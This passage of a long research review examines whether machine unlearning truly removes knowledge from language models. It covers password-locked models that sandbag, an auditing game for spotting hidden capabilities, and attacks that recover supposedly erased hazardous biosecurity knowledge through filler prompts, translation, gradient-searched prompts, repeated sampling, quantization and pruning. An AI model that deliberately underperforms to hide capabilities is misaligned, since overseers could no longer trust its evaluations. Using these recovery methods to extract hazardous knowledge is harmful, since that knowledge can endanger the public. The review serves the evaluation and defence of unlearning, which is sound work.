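A tester who has no demonstrations but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning, which has the model produce many answers and strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on both coding tasks. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a billion-weight model that gave few correct answers to strengthen. It generally failed when the locked model produced random tokens. These results are a problem for the monotone-elicitation assumption, because an unlearning method that makes right answers extremely rare could defeat reinforcement learning while leaving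 the knowledge in place, and the lower score would look like better removal.

Greenblatt and colleagues ran two checks on these results. The first addressed the concern that fine-tuning adds only a superficial lock, which further fine-tuning easily undoes. They trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, to apply sequences of simple functions, and built the lock into some of them from the start of training. Those models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterward, though the number was still small. In the second check, they fine-tuned locked models on weak answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, so a little of the recovery may come from disturbing the lock rather than from the correct answers. This effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations.

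### The best elicitation depends on the lock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues introduced the circuit-broken lock and compared it with the ordinary password lock. They tried prompting, fine-tuning and steering (altering a model's internal states while it runs). On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability under both locks, and steering failed under both. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. They concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can, and their results suggested that combining techniques helps.

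A later comparison complicates that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested Mistral models with the same two kinds of lock. Besides fine-tuning, they tried showing the model five worked examples, prefilling (writing the first words of its answer for it) and adding random noise to its weights. These are the resulting accuracies on multiple-choice questions, in percent, for a base model and for one trained to follow instructions:

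| Elicitation | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

The two base models swap ranks, as in the worked example. With five worked examples, the password-locked model scores 31 points higher than the circuit-broken one. After fine-tuning of all the weights, it scores 30 points lower. Results varied a lot between fine-tuning runs, but not enough to explain a reversal of that size.

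No single method in the table is safe to rely on alone. Worked examples did best on both password-locked models, prefilling on the circuit-broken base model, and fine-tuning a small add-on on the circuit-broken instruct model. The password-locked instruct model scored at most 21.5% after fine-tuning, which is below chance, but 51.4% when shown five examples. The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuning used too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, and if the locked models got about as few, the result agrees with the finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds. If so, fine-tuning is a strong way to elicit a capability only when the tester has enough good training data.

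Noise gave the most contradictory results. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found that it tripled one password-locked model's score on WMDP and multiplied another's score on school mathematics by five. When the prompt included the password, noise produced almost no improvement. Random noise adds no knowledge of biology, so a rise like this is good evidence that the model already had that knowledge. But Tice and colleagues report the best result from hundreds of noisy copies, while Niyigaba and colleagues report an average over five trials, and the two studies also used different locks. A score that doesn't rise under noise is therefore little evidence that the capability is absent.

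### Larger models and false alarms

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four open models with 20 to 70 billion weights, which they instructed to answer wrongly instead of locking. This is a much shallower kind of suppression, but the best elicitation method still varied from model to model. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's WMDP score by 34 points, while fine-tuning a small add-on raised it by 18. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gains were 8 points from the worked examples and 43 from fine-tuning. The worked examples lowered the score of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights by 5 points.

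In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic describe a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were versions of Llama-3.3-70B with password locks that made them imitate a model with 8 billion weights on some or all of the tests. The other team had to work out which models had hidden capabilities. When it was not allowed to train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting misled the team because one of the locked models gained less from new prompts than some models with no hidden capabilities.

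Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test in question worked far better. It raised both locked models to their password scores or higher, although the result for one of them came from later analysis because the team ran out of time during the contest. Even with this method available, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because fine-tuning also improved models with no lock, which led to false alarms. One of these models gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

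On a hacking test, the password raised one locked model's score by 13 points, while fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35, which gives $R \approx 2.7$. A value that far above 1 means that fine-tuning did more than undo the lock. It may have taught the model something, or brought out ability that the password had not. Taylor and colleagues also kept the stage of each training run that gave the largest gain, which pushes all these figures upward.

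The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Training the broadly locked model on one test improved its scores on others, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found. The other model was locked only on hacking tasks with tools, and training on unrelated tests did not work against this kind of narrow lock. Unlearning usually targets a narrow subject, so a tester who fine-tunes on general material may miss a capability that remains.

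### From password locks to unlearning

Password-locked models prove that a model can score low and still have the skill, but they don't show how often this happens after unlearning. Taylor and colleagues forbade the first team from lowering an unlocked model's scores by more than five points because they knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost a capability.

A password lock may be easier to undo than unlearning, because the training that creates the lock includes correct answers alongside the password and so maintains the skill. Unlearning doesn't train the model to keep the skill it targets, and may destroy part of it. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models had recently been trained to do the hidden task well, which may have made the skill unusually easy to elicit. Some locks are also less specific to the password than intended. Tan and colleagues found that the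 internal traces of a wrong password in the right format unlocked their models about as well as those of the real one.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU models to answer badly even after seeing a correct worked example, a defence that the usual unlearning losses don't include. Circuit breaking resisted several elicitation methods that worked on simpler locks. Circuit breaking and RMU both act on internal representations, so the high miss rates on circuit-broken models may be the more relevant warning for people testing RMU, though the two methods aren't equivalent.

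Another limitation is that the locked models in these experiments have at most 70 billion weights and are far less capable than the best models of 2026. A more capable model might need fewer demonstrations to recover a skill, but it might also learn a lock that is harder to undo, so it isn't clear whether the miss rate would rise or fall.

Testers can still use locked models to rule out elicitation methods. If a method fails to elicit a skill known to be present in a locked model, its failure on an unlearned model is weak evidence of removal. Success on locked models is less conclusive, because the method may still miss knowledge that unlearning suppressed in another way.

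## Asking the same model in other ways

Nobody knows how much of a capability is left after unlearning, unlike with a password lock. The easiest way to look for it is to change the question, its language, the answer format or the number of attempts, without changing the weights. A prompt without relevant facts adds no knowledge, just as random noise in the weights adds none, so any rise above chance must come from knowledge still in the model.

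### The model that forgot Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic words replaced names and terms from the Harry Potter books. Afterward, the model generated text describing Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and his two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon".

Their measure of success, Familiarity, uses GPT-4 as a grader. The model continues a passage about Harry Potter and gets 1 point if it adds a name or detail unique to the books, 0.2 points if it adds something only typical of them, such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The unlearned model averaged 0.09, 77% below the original model, which implies an original average of about 0.39.

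Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, put the same model through eight more tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity fell for both models, and the unlearned one stayed lower |
| Two jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| The first lines of the first book, or a plot summary, in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
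| Fine-tuning on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | After 8,000, Familiarity came close to the original model's starting level |
| Trivia questions | The unlearned model beat the original on short answers and came close on two-option questions |
| Reading answers from internal states | On easy questions, this worked as well as in the original |
| Telling the original model to feign ignorance | Its Familiarity fell, but not as far as after unlearning |
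| Related subjects | Familiarity fell in four of five, including English mythology |

The 8,000 sentences are about a tenth of the series. Lynch and colleagues gave the original model the same fine-tuning, and it stayed ahead of the unlearned one. Some of the unlearned model's gain may also be new learning, since the sentences came from the books.

The trivia result is the strongest evidence against removal, because it required no attack. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the Familiarity metric unduly favors this unlearning method. A model scores on Familiarity by producing Harry Potter vocabulary, which the unlearning trained it to avoid, whereas a two-option question requires only an A or a B. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because a short answer about Harry Potter often has to include a name from the books. The unlearning data was running text, and the avoidance learned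 from it apparently did not carry over to answering questions.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports a different result for languages, with questions in Russian drawing Harry Potter facts out of an unlearned model "very easily". Its examples are direct questions about who the main characters are, while Lynch and colleagues averaged over many continuations in languages that the original model handled poorly. Both results can be right, because a few correct answers show that some knowledge survived but not how much. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, later automated the search for revealing prompts and got details of the books out of models that had passed as successfully unlearned.

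### What a rise of 1,750% means

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) tested hazardous knowledge rather than novels. They tried about 40 kinds of prompt on models unlearned with RMU or with LLMU, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term. Some prompts began with five solved questions from another subject. Others added filler text, translated the question, turned it into a poem or a conversation, or replaced technical terms with plain ones.

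The largest gain they report, 1,750%, came from translating WMDP's cybersecurity questions into Farsi for a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with LLMU. Accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing and the original model's 46.6%.

Usually, a score of 1% on four-option questions would suggest that a model was avoiding the right answers. Here the cause is simpler. Doshi and Cooper Stickland had the models write their answers and counted everything except a valid choice as wrong, and this model hardly ever made a choice. They also report accuracy on the questions that each model did answer. Dividing overall accuracy by that figure gives the share of questions answered. These are the values in percent, for the plain question and then for the best prompt:

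| Model, method and WMDP subject | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 |
| Llama, LLMU, biosecurity | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 |
| Llama, RMU, biosecurity | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| Zephyr, RMU, biosecurity | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 39.1 → 32.1 |

In the Farsi case, the model became far more willing to answer and slightly less accurate when it did. It was still right on 46.8% of the questions it answered, which matches the original model's accuracy on all the questions. It may have picked the easier questions, but 46.8% is far above chance, and the model would have scored about 33% overall if it had guessed on the rest. This is good evidence that the knowledge survived, although the 1,750% figure mostly reflects how close to zero the starting score was.

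The RMU results are much weaker evidence than they look. The best prompt doubled Zephyr's biosecurity score, but only to 29.3%. Li and colleagues, who released the model that Doshi and Cooper Stickland used, had already measured 31.2% for RMU on Zephyr. The standard test does not penalise a model for failing to answer, so the prompts only recovered points lost to the stricter format. Doshi and Cooper Stickland also selected unlearned models that scored below 20% on the plain questions, which favours models that rarely answer.

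### Why a prompt can work on one method and fail on another

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) avoided this confusion in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* by recording both the answer a model wrote and the letter it gave the highest probability. They tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions. One was ELM (erasure of language memory), which trains a model to lower the probability of words that it would itself predict from an expert on the unwanted subject rather than from a novice.

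*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELM and reported WMDP scores near chance with general ability intact. Jang, Hossain and colleagues got similar results on the standard test. Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after either ELM or RMU, so the two methods looked equally good.

They then put a meaningless passage of Hindi in front of each English question. The ELM model's accuracy rose to 57.3%, three-quarters of the way back to the original model's score, while the RMU model stayed at about 31%. By the earlier formula, $S = 0.25 + 0.75\,kr$, a score of 57.3% requires $kr = 0.43$. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, the ELM model must still retain the answers to at least 43% of the questions. The same calculation gives a minimum of 55% for the original model. Three other ELM models, built on Mistral and Llama, also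 rose, from 29–34% to 47–59%.

The ELM model scored 29% when Jang, Hossain and colleagues translated the questions into Hindi, so the language alone does not explain the gain from Hindi filler. With English or Latin filler, it scored about 40%, which is a real gain but much smaller than the one from Hindi filler. The researchers do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that the way Hindi text splits into tokens may disrupt the learned suppression.

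A plausible explanation is that suppression needs a trigger. ELM trains a model to make expert words less likely after text that resembles the forget set. A long filler passage makes the whole input resemble the forget set less, so the suppression weakens and $r$ rises. RMU scrambles the representation of the hazardous text itself, and the technical terms that trigger the scrambling are still in the question, whatever comes before them. On this account, a prompt works only if it removes the trigger that a particular method has created.

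The letter probabilities also explain the earlier RMU results. The RMU model gave a valid letter for only 37% of the plain questions, and it was right on 39% of those. On the others, its most probable letter was right 25% of the time, so making it answer more often gains nothing beyond guessing. This doesn't prove that RMU removed the knowledge, since a tester could also compare the probabilities of the full answer texts or look inside the model, but dozens of prompts failed to bring it out.

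### Searching for the worst prompt

A fixed list of prompts may leave out the one that works. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore searched for prompts designed to break each model. They used three attacks. One uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that makes the right answers more likely, which requires access to the weights but doesn't change them. The other two work only through conversation with the model. Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth attack because its prompts gave away answers or hints.

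Besides RMU, ELM and NPO, they tested SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, and OrthoGrad, which adjusts each forgetting step so that it interferes less with the retain set. These are the accuracies on biosecurity questions, in percent, for the plain question and then for the most successful attack:

| Method | Llama-3-8B (original 69.1) | Zephyr-7B (original 65.9) |
|---|---|---|
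| RMU | 25.0 → 28.1 | 31.7 → 36.4 |
| ELM | 33.2 → 49.1 | 26.6 → 54.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 → 54.2 | 25.3 → 51.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 → 60.1 | 45.6 → 41.4 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 → 62.5 | 30.7 → 47.4 |

On Zephyr, NPO has the lowest score on the standard benchmark, 6 points below RMU, but under attack it scores 15 points above RMU. A developer choosing between the two by the standard benchmark would pick NPO, the model from which attacks recover more knowledge. This contradicts the claim that two models keep the same order under every elicitation. On Llama, RMU and SimNPO are about a point apart on the standard benchmark and 32 points apart under attack.

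On Llama, only the gradient attack produced large gains. The two conversational attacks left every method at 26% or less, so an evaluator who tried only those would have passed all five. On Zephyr with ELM, however, one of the conversational attacks did better than the gradient attack.

RMU's resistance on Llama is less impressive because the model also lost other abilities. Its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. Diamant and colleagues also wrote 100 safe but expert-level biology questions close to the hazardous material, and the model's accuracy on those fell from 100% to 26%. The model can barely do advanced biology of any kind, so its failure to answer hazardous questions is little evidence of selective removal. RMU did better on Zephyr, where MMLU fell by only a point, although accuracy on the nearby safe questions still fell by half.

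Another of their experiments is consistent with the idea that text resembling the forget set triggers the suppression. They put solved questions before the hazardous one and varied how closely these examples resembled the forget set. The ELM version of Zephyr scored 26.6% without examples, 55.8% with ordinary school and college biology questions, 47.1% with safe expert-level questions, and 39.7% with hazardous questions. If the examples were teaching the model something, the more relevant ones should have helped more, but they helped less.

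For most other methods, the solved questions lowered accuracy to about 25%. Several quite different models scored exactly 24.67%, probably because each gave the same letter for every question. A low score from an elicitation that breaks the model this way is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Near-perfect scores on fictional authors

Judging an unlearned model by comparing it with a retrained one can be just as misleading as relying on a low benchmark score. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this standard with *TOFU*'s 200 invented authors. Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, from the end of November 2026, presents the same work.

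Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all the authors and applied six unlearning methods. They left two of these out of the attacks because those two act only through the prompt and did very badly on the plain test for larger forget sets. The other four were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO also rewards the model for plausible false answers. Each of the four had to make the model forget two authors, covered by 40 questions.

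Forget Quality, the plain measure, is the p-value of *TOFU*'s statistical test. A value near 1 means the test found no difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the two authors. For the attacks, a second language model wrote questions in eight styles and revised those that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

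| Method | Forget Quality | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

Unlearning thus reduced leakage by only 3 to 15 points compared with the model that had not been put through unlearning. The near-perfect Forget Quality is partly due to the small sample. With 40 questions, the test can miss fairly large differences, and a high p-value shows only that it didn't find one.

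But the leakage figures are also hard to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues give no rate for a model that was not trained on data about the authors. Their main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name. The automatic scoring is also lenient. It matched a human reader's judgment on seven of ten replies, and in two of the other three it counted a false answer as a leak. One of those false answers gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer.

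Other replies can't be guesses. An NPO model repeated, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his prose. Some of the knowledge clearly survived, but these figures don't show whether most of it did.

By contrast, when Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the replies leaked. They measured leakage differently here, by how much a reply's wording overlapped with the reference answer. This measure could miss a correct reply written in a different language from the reference, which might explain why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored exactly zero. The two leakage rates are therefore not comparable, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

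### Taking many samples

Most benchmarks that ask for a written answer use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Suppose an unlearned model begins a wrong answer with probability 60% and the right one with probability 2%. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer every time, however often someone asks. Real services usually sample instead, so each token appears about as often as its probability implies. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer in one sample, the probability of at least one right answer in $k$ independent samples is

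$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.02$, this is 2% for one sample, 48% for 32 and 92% for 128.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that once an unlearned model happens to produce the first token of a forgotten answer, it often continues the answer with high confidence. An unlearning method can therefore look successful under greedy decoding by making that first token slightly less probable than another.

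They drew 200 samples for each question. If $c$ of the $n$ samples are right, they estimate the chance of at least one right answer among $k$ as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the same idea applied to drawing $k$ of the existing samples without replacement. On the invented authors, with a one-billion-weight Llama model, another language model judged whether each reply implied the true answer. The percentages of questions with at least one such reply were:

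| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Going from one sample to 128 raised the NPO model's score from 20.6% to 74.5%, but a model that had never seen the authors also rose, to 62.2%. Only the NPO model's excess over that model is evidence of surviving knowledge. The excess was about 4 points with one sample and 12 with 128, so repeated sampling did reveal more knowledge, though far less than you would infer from the NPO model's raw scores. If every question had the same $p$ of 0.206, the NPO model would have reached almost 100% long before 128 samples. It reached only 74.5% because $p$ varies widely between questions, and for about a quarter of them the model hardly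 ever gave the right answer.

Part of the retrained model's score comes from lucky guesses, and part may come from judging errors, which accumulate by the same formula. A judge that accepts one in 200 wrong replies will accept at least one of 128 wrong replies about 47% of the time. One of the paper's examples shows why the comparison with the retrained model is needed. In a news story, the number 666 bus to Hel, in Poland, was renumbered 669. Asked for the new number, the NPO model gave an irrelevant answer under greedy decoding and the right number in one of 64 samples, and the model retrained without the story did the same.

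Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that samples from the model during unlearning and adds every leaked answer to the forget set. They present its near-zero figures as a success, which they are for a company that wants to keep certain facts out of its replies. But the figures are suspicious as evidence of removal, for the same reason as a multiple-choice score below chance. A model never trained on the authors would guess the true answer to most questions within 128 tries, so one that almost never does has probably learned to avoid it.

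Repeated sampling works badly on multiple-choice questions because someone who guesses among four letters eight times will pick the right one at least once 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that RMU's "leakage" on WMDP's four-option questions grows with the number of samples, but much of that growth could be guessing. Their test with free-form answers avoids this problem, and the RMU model still leaked more as they took more samples.

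How much an attacker gains from many samples also depends on whether they can recognise a correct one. Someone who asks for attack code can run each version and keep one that works, but someone who asks for a biological fact and gets 126 wrong answers and 2 right ones may have no way to tell which are right.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many services set a cutoff, called top-p, that excludes improbable tokens before sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that with a strict cutoff, leakage about the invented authors barely grew with more samples, even at a high temperature, which makes output more random. A company can fix the cutoff and limit how many samples each customer takes, but anyone running an open-weight model can choose both.

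## Rounding and pruning the weights

Unlike new prompts and repeated sampling, quantization and pruning change a model's weights, though without any training. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Engineers routinely do both to make models smaller and cheaper to run. If a model then scores higher on material it had supposedly forgotten, the earlier score was misleading, and the difference is hard to attribute to the test.

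### Why rounding cannot add knowledge

Unlike prompting or fine-tuning, rounding involves no text, and the questions stay the same. According to the data-processing inequality, applying a fixed rule to data, without consulting any other source, cannot produce a result that contains more information about the world than the data did. Here the data are the unlearned model's weights, so any information the rounded model contains about the forgotten material was already in those weights.

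The argument holds only if the rule is fixed. Some rounding methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text (calibration text) to choose roundings that disturb the model's outputs as little as possible. If that text included the forgotten material, a little of it could in principle get into the rounded weights. The same could happen in pruning when someone uses the forget set to choose which weights to delete.

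As with repeated sampling, only a score above that of a retrained model, here rounded in the same way, is evidence of surviving knowledge.

### From 21% to 83%

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the inventors of NPO, ran this test in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They applied gradient ascent and NPO in three versions each: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. Most of their experiments used MUSE, a benchmark whose two forget sets are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For each set, MUSE supplies a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the material and another that was not trained on it.

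For the four versions that protect other abilities, Zhang and colleagues report that the unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. One of their measures gives the model the start of a passage and scores, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matches the real one. These are the scores at full precision and then at 4 bits:

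| Model | News | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 99.8 → 85.3 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 → 18.5 | 14.3 → 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 0.0 → 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 13.0 → 75.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 0.4 → 66.0 |
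| NPO, prediction penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | 12.4 → 70.9 |

Rounding barely changes the retrained model, which is the control, so the unlearned models that score far above it after rounding must have kept the text. Their other abilities also moved back toward the original's. On news, the retain-set score of NPO with retain training rose from 38.6 to 48.2, the same as the rounded original's. So rounding seems to have brought the unlearned model very close to the original again. Gradient ascent alone seems unaffected by rounding only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the retain set.

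The percentages somewhat overstate the recovery. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty on the novels, Zhang and colleagues give 13% before rounding and 89% after. These figures match the unlearned model's score divided by the original's at the same precision (13.0/99.8 and 75.6/85.3). By that measure, the retrained model "retains" 54% of the news text at 4 bits, though it was never trained on that text. A fairer scale runs from the rounded retrained model (0%) to the rounded original (100%). On that scale, rounding recovered 99% on news and 80% on the novels for NPO with the prediction penalty, but 41% and only 6% for gradient ascent with retain training.

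Rounding to 8 bits changed little. GPTQ and AWQ, which used general calibration text, gave about the same results on news as plain rounding, so calibration does not explain the recovery. RMU also failed, with its score on the novels rising from 14.2 to 50.5 after rounding. However, this RMU model was already a poor example of unlearning, since it scored zero on the retain set before rounding.

Recovery was weaker on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, who presumably appeared in the model's original training data. Accuracy on plain questions rose from 27.6% to 49.3% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent and from 36.1% to 42.7% for the one unlearned with NPO. The original model scored 76.4%.

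### How an edit disappears

A 4-bit format allows only 16 values. Suppose these are 0.10 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both numbers round to 0.5, which undoes the edit. An 8-bit format over the same range has steps of about 0.006, so the two numbers round to different values.

Methods that keep other abilities intact tend to make small edits, because the same weights support many abilities and a large change to remove one would damage the others. Developers therefore choose a low learning rate, which keeps each training step small, and the retain loss helps keep the weights near their original values. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE uses a rate of 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the peak rate in the original training of Llama-3-8B.

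Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured the edits after gradient ascent with retain training on the news articles. The average weight had moved by about 0.00003, and 83% had not changed at all. A single 4-bit grid for the whole model would have steps of 0.268, and more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. (Practical 4-bit formats fit a finer grid to each small group of weights.)

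This cannot be the whole explanation, because 99% of the weights also rounded to the same value at 8 bits, where unlearning generally survives. Small edits don't always vanish. A weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses the boundary at 0.55 and rounds to 0.6, so rounding turns an edit of 0.02 into one of 0.10. If the weights lie evenly between grid points, an edit of 0.02 crosses a boundary one time in five, and the average change after rounding is

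$$0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02,$$

the same as before. For any one weight the result is erratic. Over 10,000 independent weights, though, the intended changes add up to 200 and the typical rounding error to only about 4.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, therefore looked for something that stops the errors from averaging out, and found it in the training software. Many unlearning programs store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the storable values are about 0.0001 apart, so a training step of 0.00001 is lost when the program saves the weight, and repeated steps never add up. Only weights close to zero can move, because the storable values are denser there. In the MUSE software that Zhang and colleagues used, about 83% of the weights never moved, and 99% of those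 that did had started within 0.004 of zero. Coarse 4-bit formats round such weights to zero or the nearest storable values both before and after unlearning, which erases most of the edit.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program saved each step, making it round up or down at random with odds that kept the average correct. With NPO and retain training on the news articles, 92% of the weights then changed, and the score after 4-bit rounding fell from 30.2 to 0.09. Those models had forgotten far more than a retrained model would, so the researchers also compared runs that stopped earlier. In those runs, 4-bit rounding raised the score by 24.9 points with the usual saving method and by 2.1 points with the new one. Doubling the learning rate also nearly removed the recovery.

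Five of the seven public unlearning programs they examined have this flaw by default when run on a single processor. The large recovery figures therefore partly reflect a software setting and are weaker evidence about gradient ascent or NPO themselves. They still show that a low score does not prove knowledge was lost, since these models scored low while retaining the knowledge.

### Repairs and what they cost

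Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair called SURE, which makes larger edits in fewer places. It raises the learning rate about tenfold but trains only the parts of the network where the forget loss has the steepest gradients. On the novels, NPO with retain training scored 66.0 after rounding. With SURE added, it scored 0.0 both before and after rounding, but its retain-set score at full precision fell from 57.0 to 46.1. With gradient ascent and retain training, adding SURE lowered a general trivia score from 6.7 to zero. On news, SURE made NPO forget much less at full precision, with a score of 23.4 instead of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

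Later results mostly support the view that larger or more concentrated edits survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and does all the unlearning in a small add-on. For NPO with retain training on the novels, this raised the retain-set score at 4 bits from 50.2 to 58.1. *KUDA* (2026) alters internal representations. Its unlearning persisted at 8 and 4 bits on MUSE and WMDP, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits.

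*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports results for another method that are harder to interpret. At 4 bits, the unlearned model's score on questions about the news articles rose by 9 points to 28.8, but the rounded retrained model scored 35.4. Because the score stayed below the retrained model's, the rise could mean that knowledge returned or only that the model avoided the questions less.

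Other repairs have done badly. Mishra and Mehreen tried to protect unlearning by forcing the model's outputs on the forget set to differ from the original's by a minimum margin. They report that this works, but in all ten settings they list for the news articles, the 4-bit score was between 24.2 and 37.0, compared with 24.4 without the repair. This isn't surprising, because a margin in the outputs doesn't guarantee larger weight changes when many tiny ones can add up to a large change in output.

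In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) did produce a model that passed a simulated 4-bit test, but its accuracy on the retain set was 4.5%, compared with 52% for plain gradient ascent, so it had little left to recover. Their simulation rounded only an add-on to the model. When they merged the add-on into the model and rounded the whole, as developers often do, the 4-bit recovery did not appear.

### Deleting weights

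The simplest kind of pruning deletes the smallest weights. It uses no text, so the data-processing argument applies in full. Yuan and Yuan tried it on a Gemma-4 model trained with NPO to forget some of *TOFU*'s invented authors. Unlearning had lowered the probability of the right answers from 62.1% to 47.5%, and pruning raised it to 60.1%. When they repeated the unlearning with the corrected way of saving weights, the probability fell to 6.2%, and pruning raised it by only 0.3 points.

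They also ran a controlled version on a billion-weight model, using high-precision arithmetic throughout. In each run they used NPO to edit the same number of weights, with the same forget set and loss. They restricted the edits to the weights nearest zero, a random selection, or the largest weights. Pruning restored 39 points in the first case and less than one point in the other two, so the outcome depended on which weights were edited.

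In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recovered much of a model's hazardous knowledge with a more selective kind of pruning. They first unlearned Zephyr-7B using a method related to RMU that adds a random vector to the representations of hazardous text. The model scored 63.9% on WMDP's biosecurity questions before unlearning, 26.8% after it, and 57.2% after pruning.

Pruning here didn't follow a fixed rule, since Dang and colleagues used forget-set text to choose which weights to prune and reported the best of 25 settings. But picking one setting out of 25 conveys less than 5 bits, far too little to supply the answers to the nearly 400 extra questions that the pruned model got right. When they chose the weights with cybersecurity text instead, the biosecurity score still rose to 57.9%. That text can't have taught the model virology, so most of its virology knowledge must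 have survived unlearning.

Recovery was much less reliable for two variants that added a vector associated with refusal or with positive sentiment. When biosecurity text guided the choice of weights to prune, pruning raised their scores from about 26% to 48% and 50%. With cybersecurity text, both scores stayed at about 30%.

### When the score stays low

A model that passes these tests may still have the knowledge. Rounding and pruning mainly undo edits that are small or that leave weights close to zero. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.74, the change survives rounding in steps of 0.10, whether it destroyed a fact or only blocked access to it. Anyone could suppress knowledge with large edits, and SURE shows that a developer can aim for such edits.

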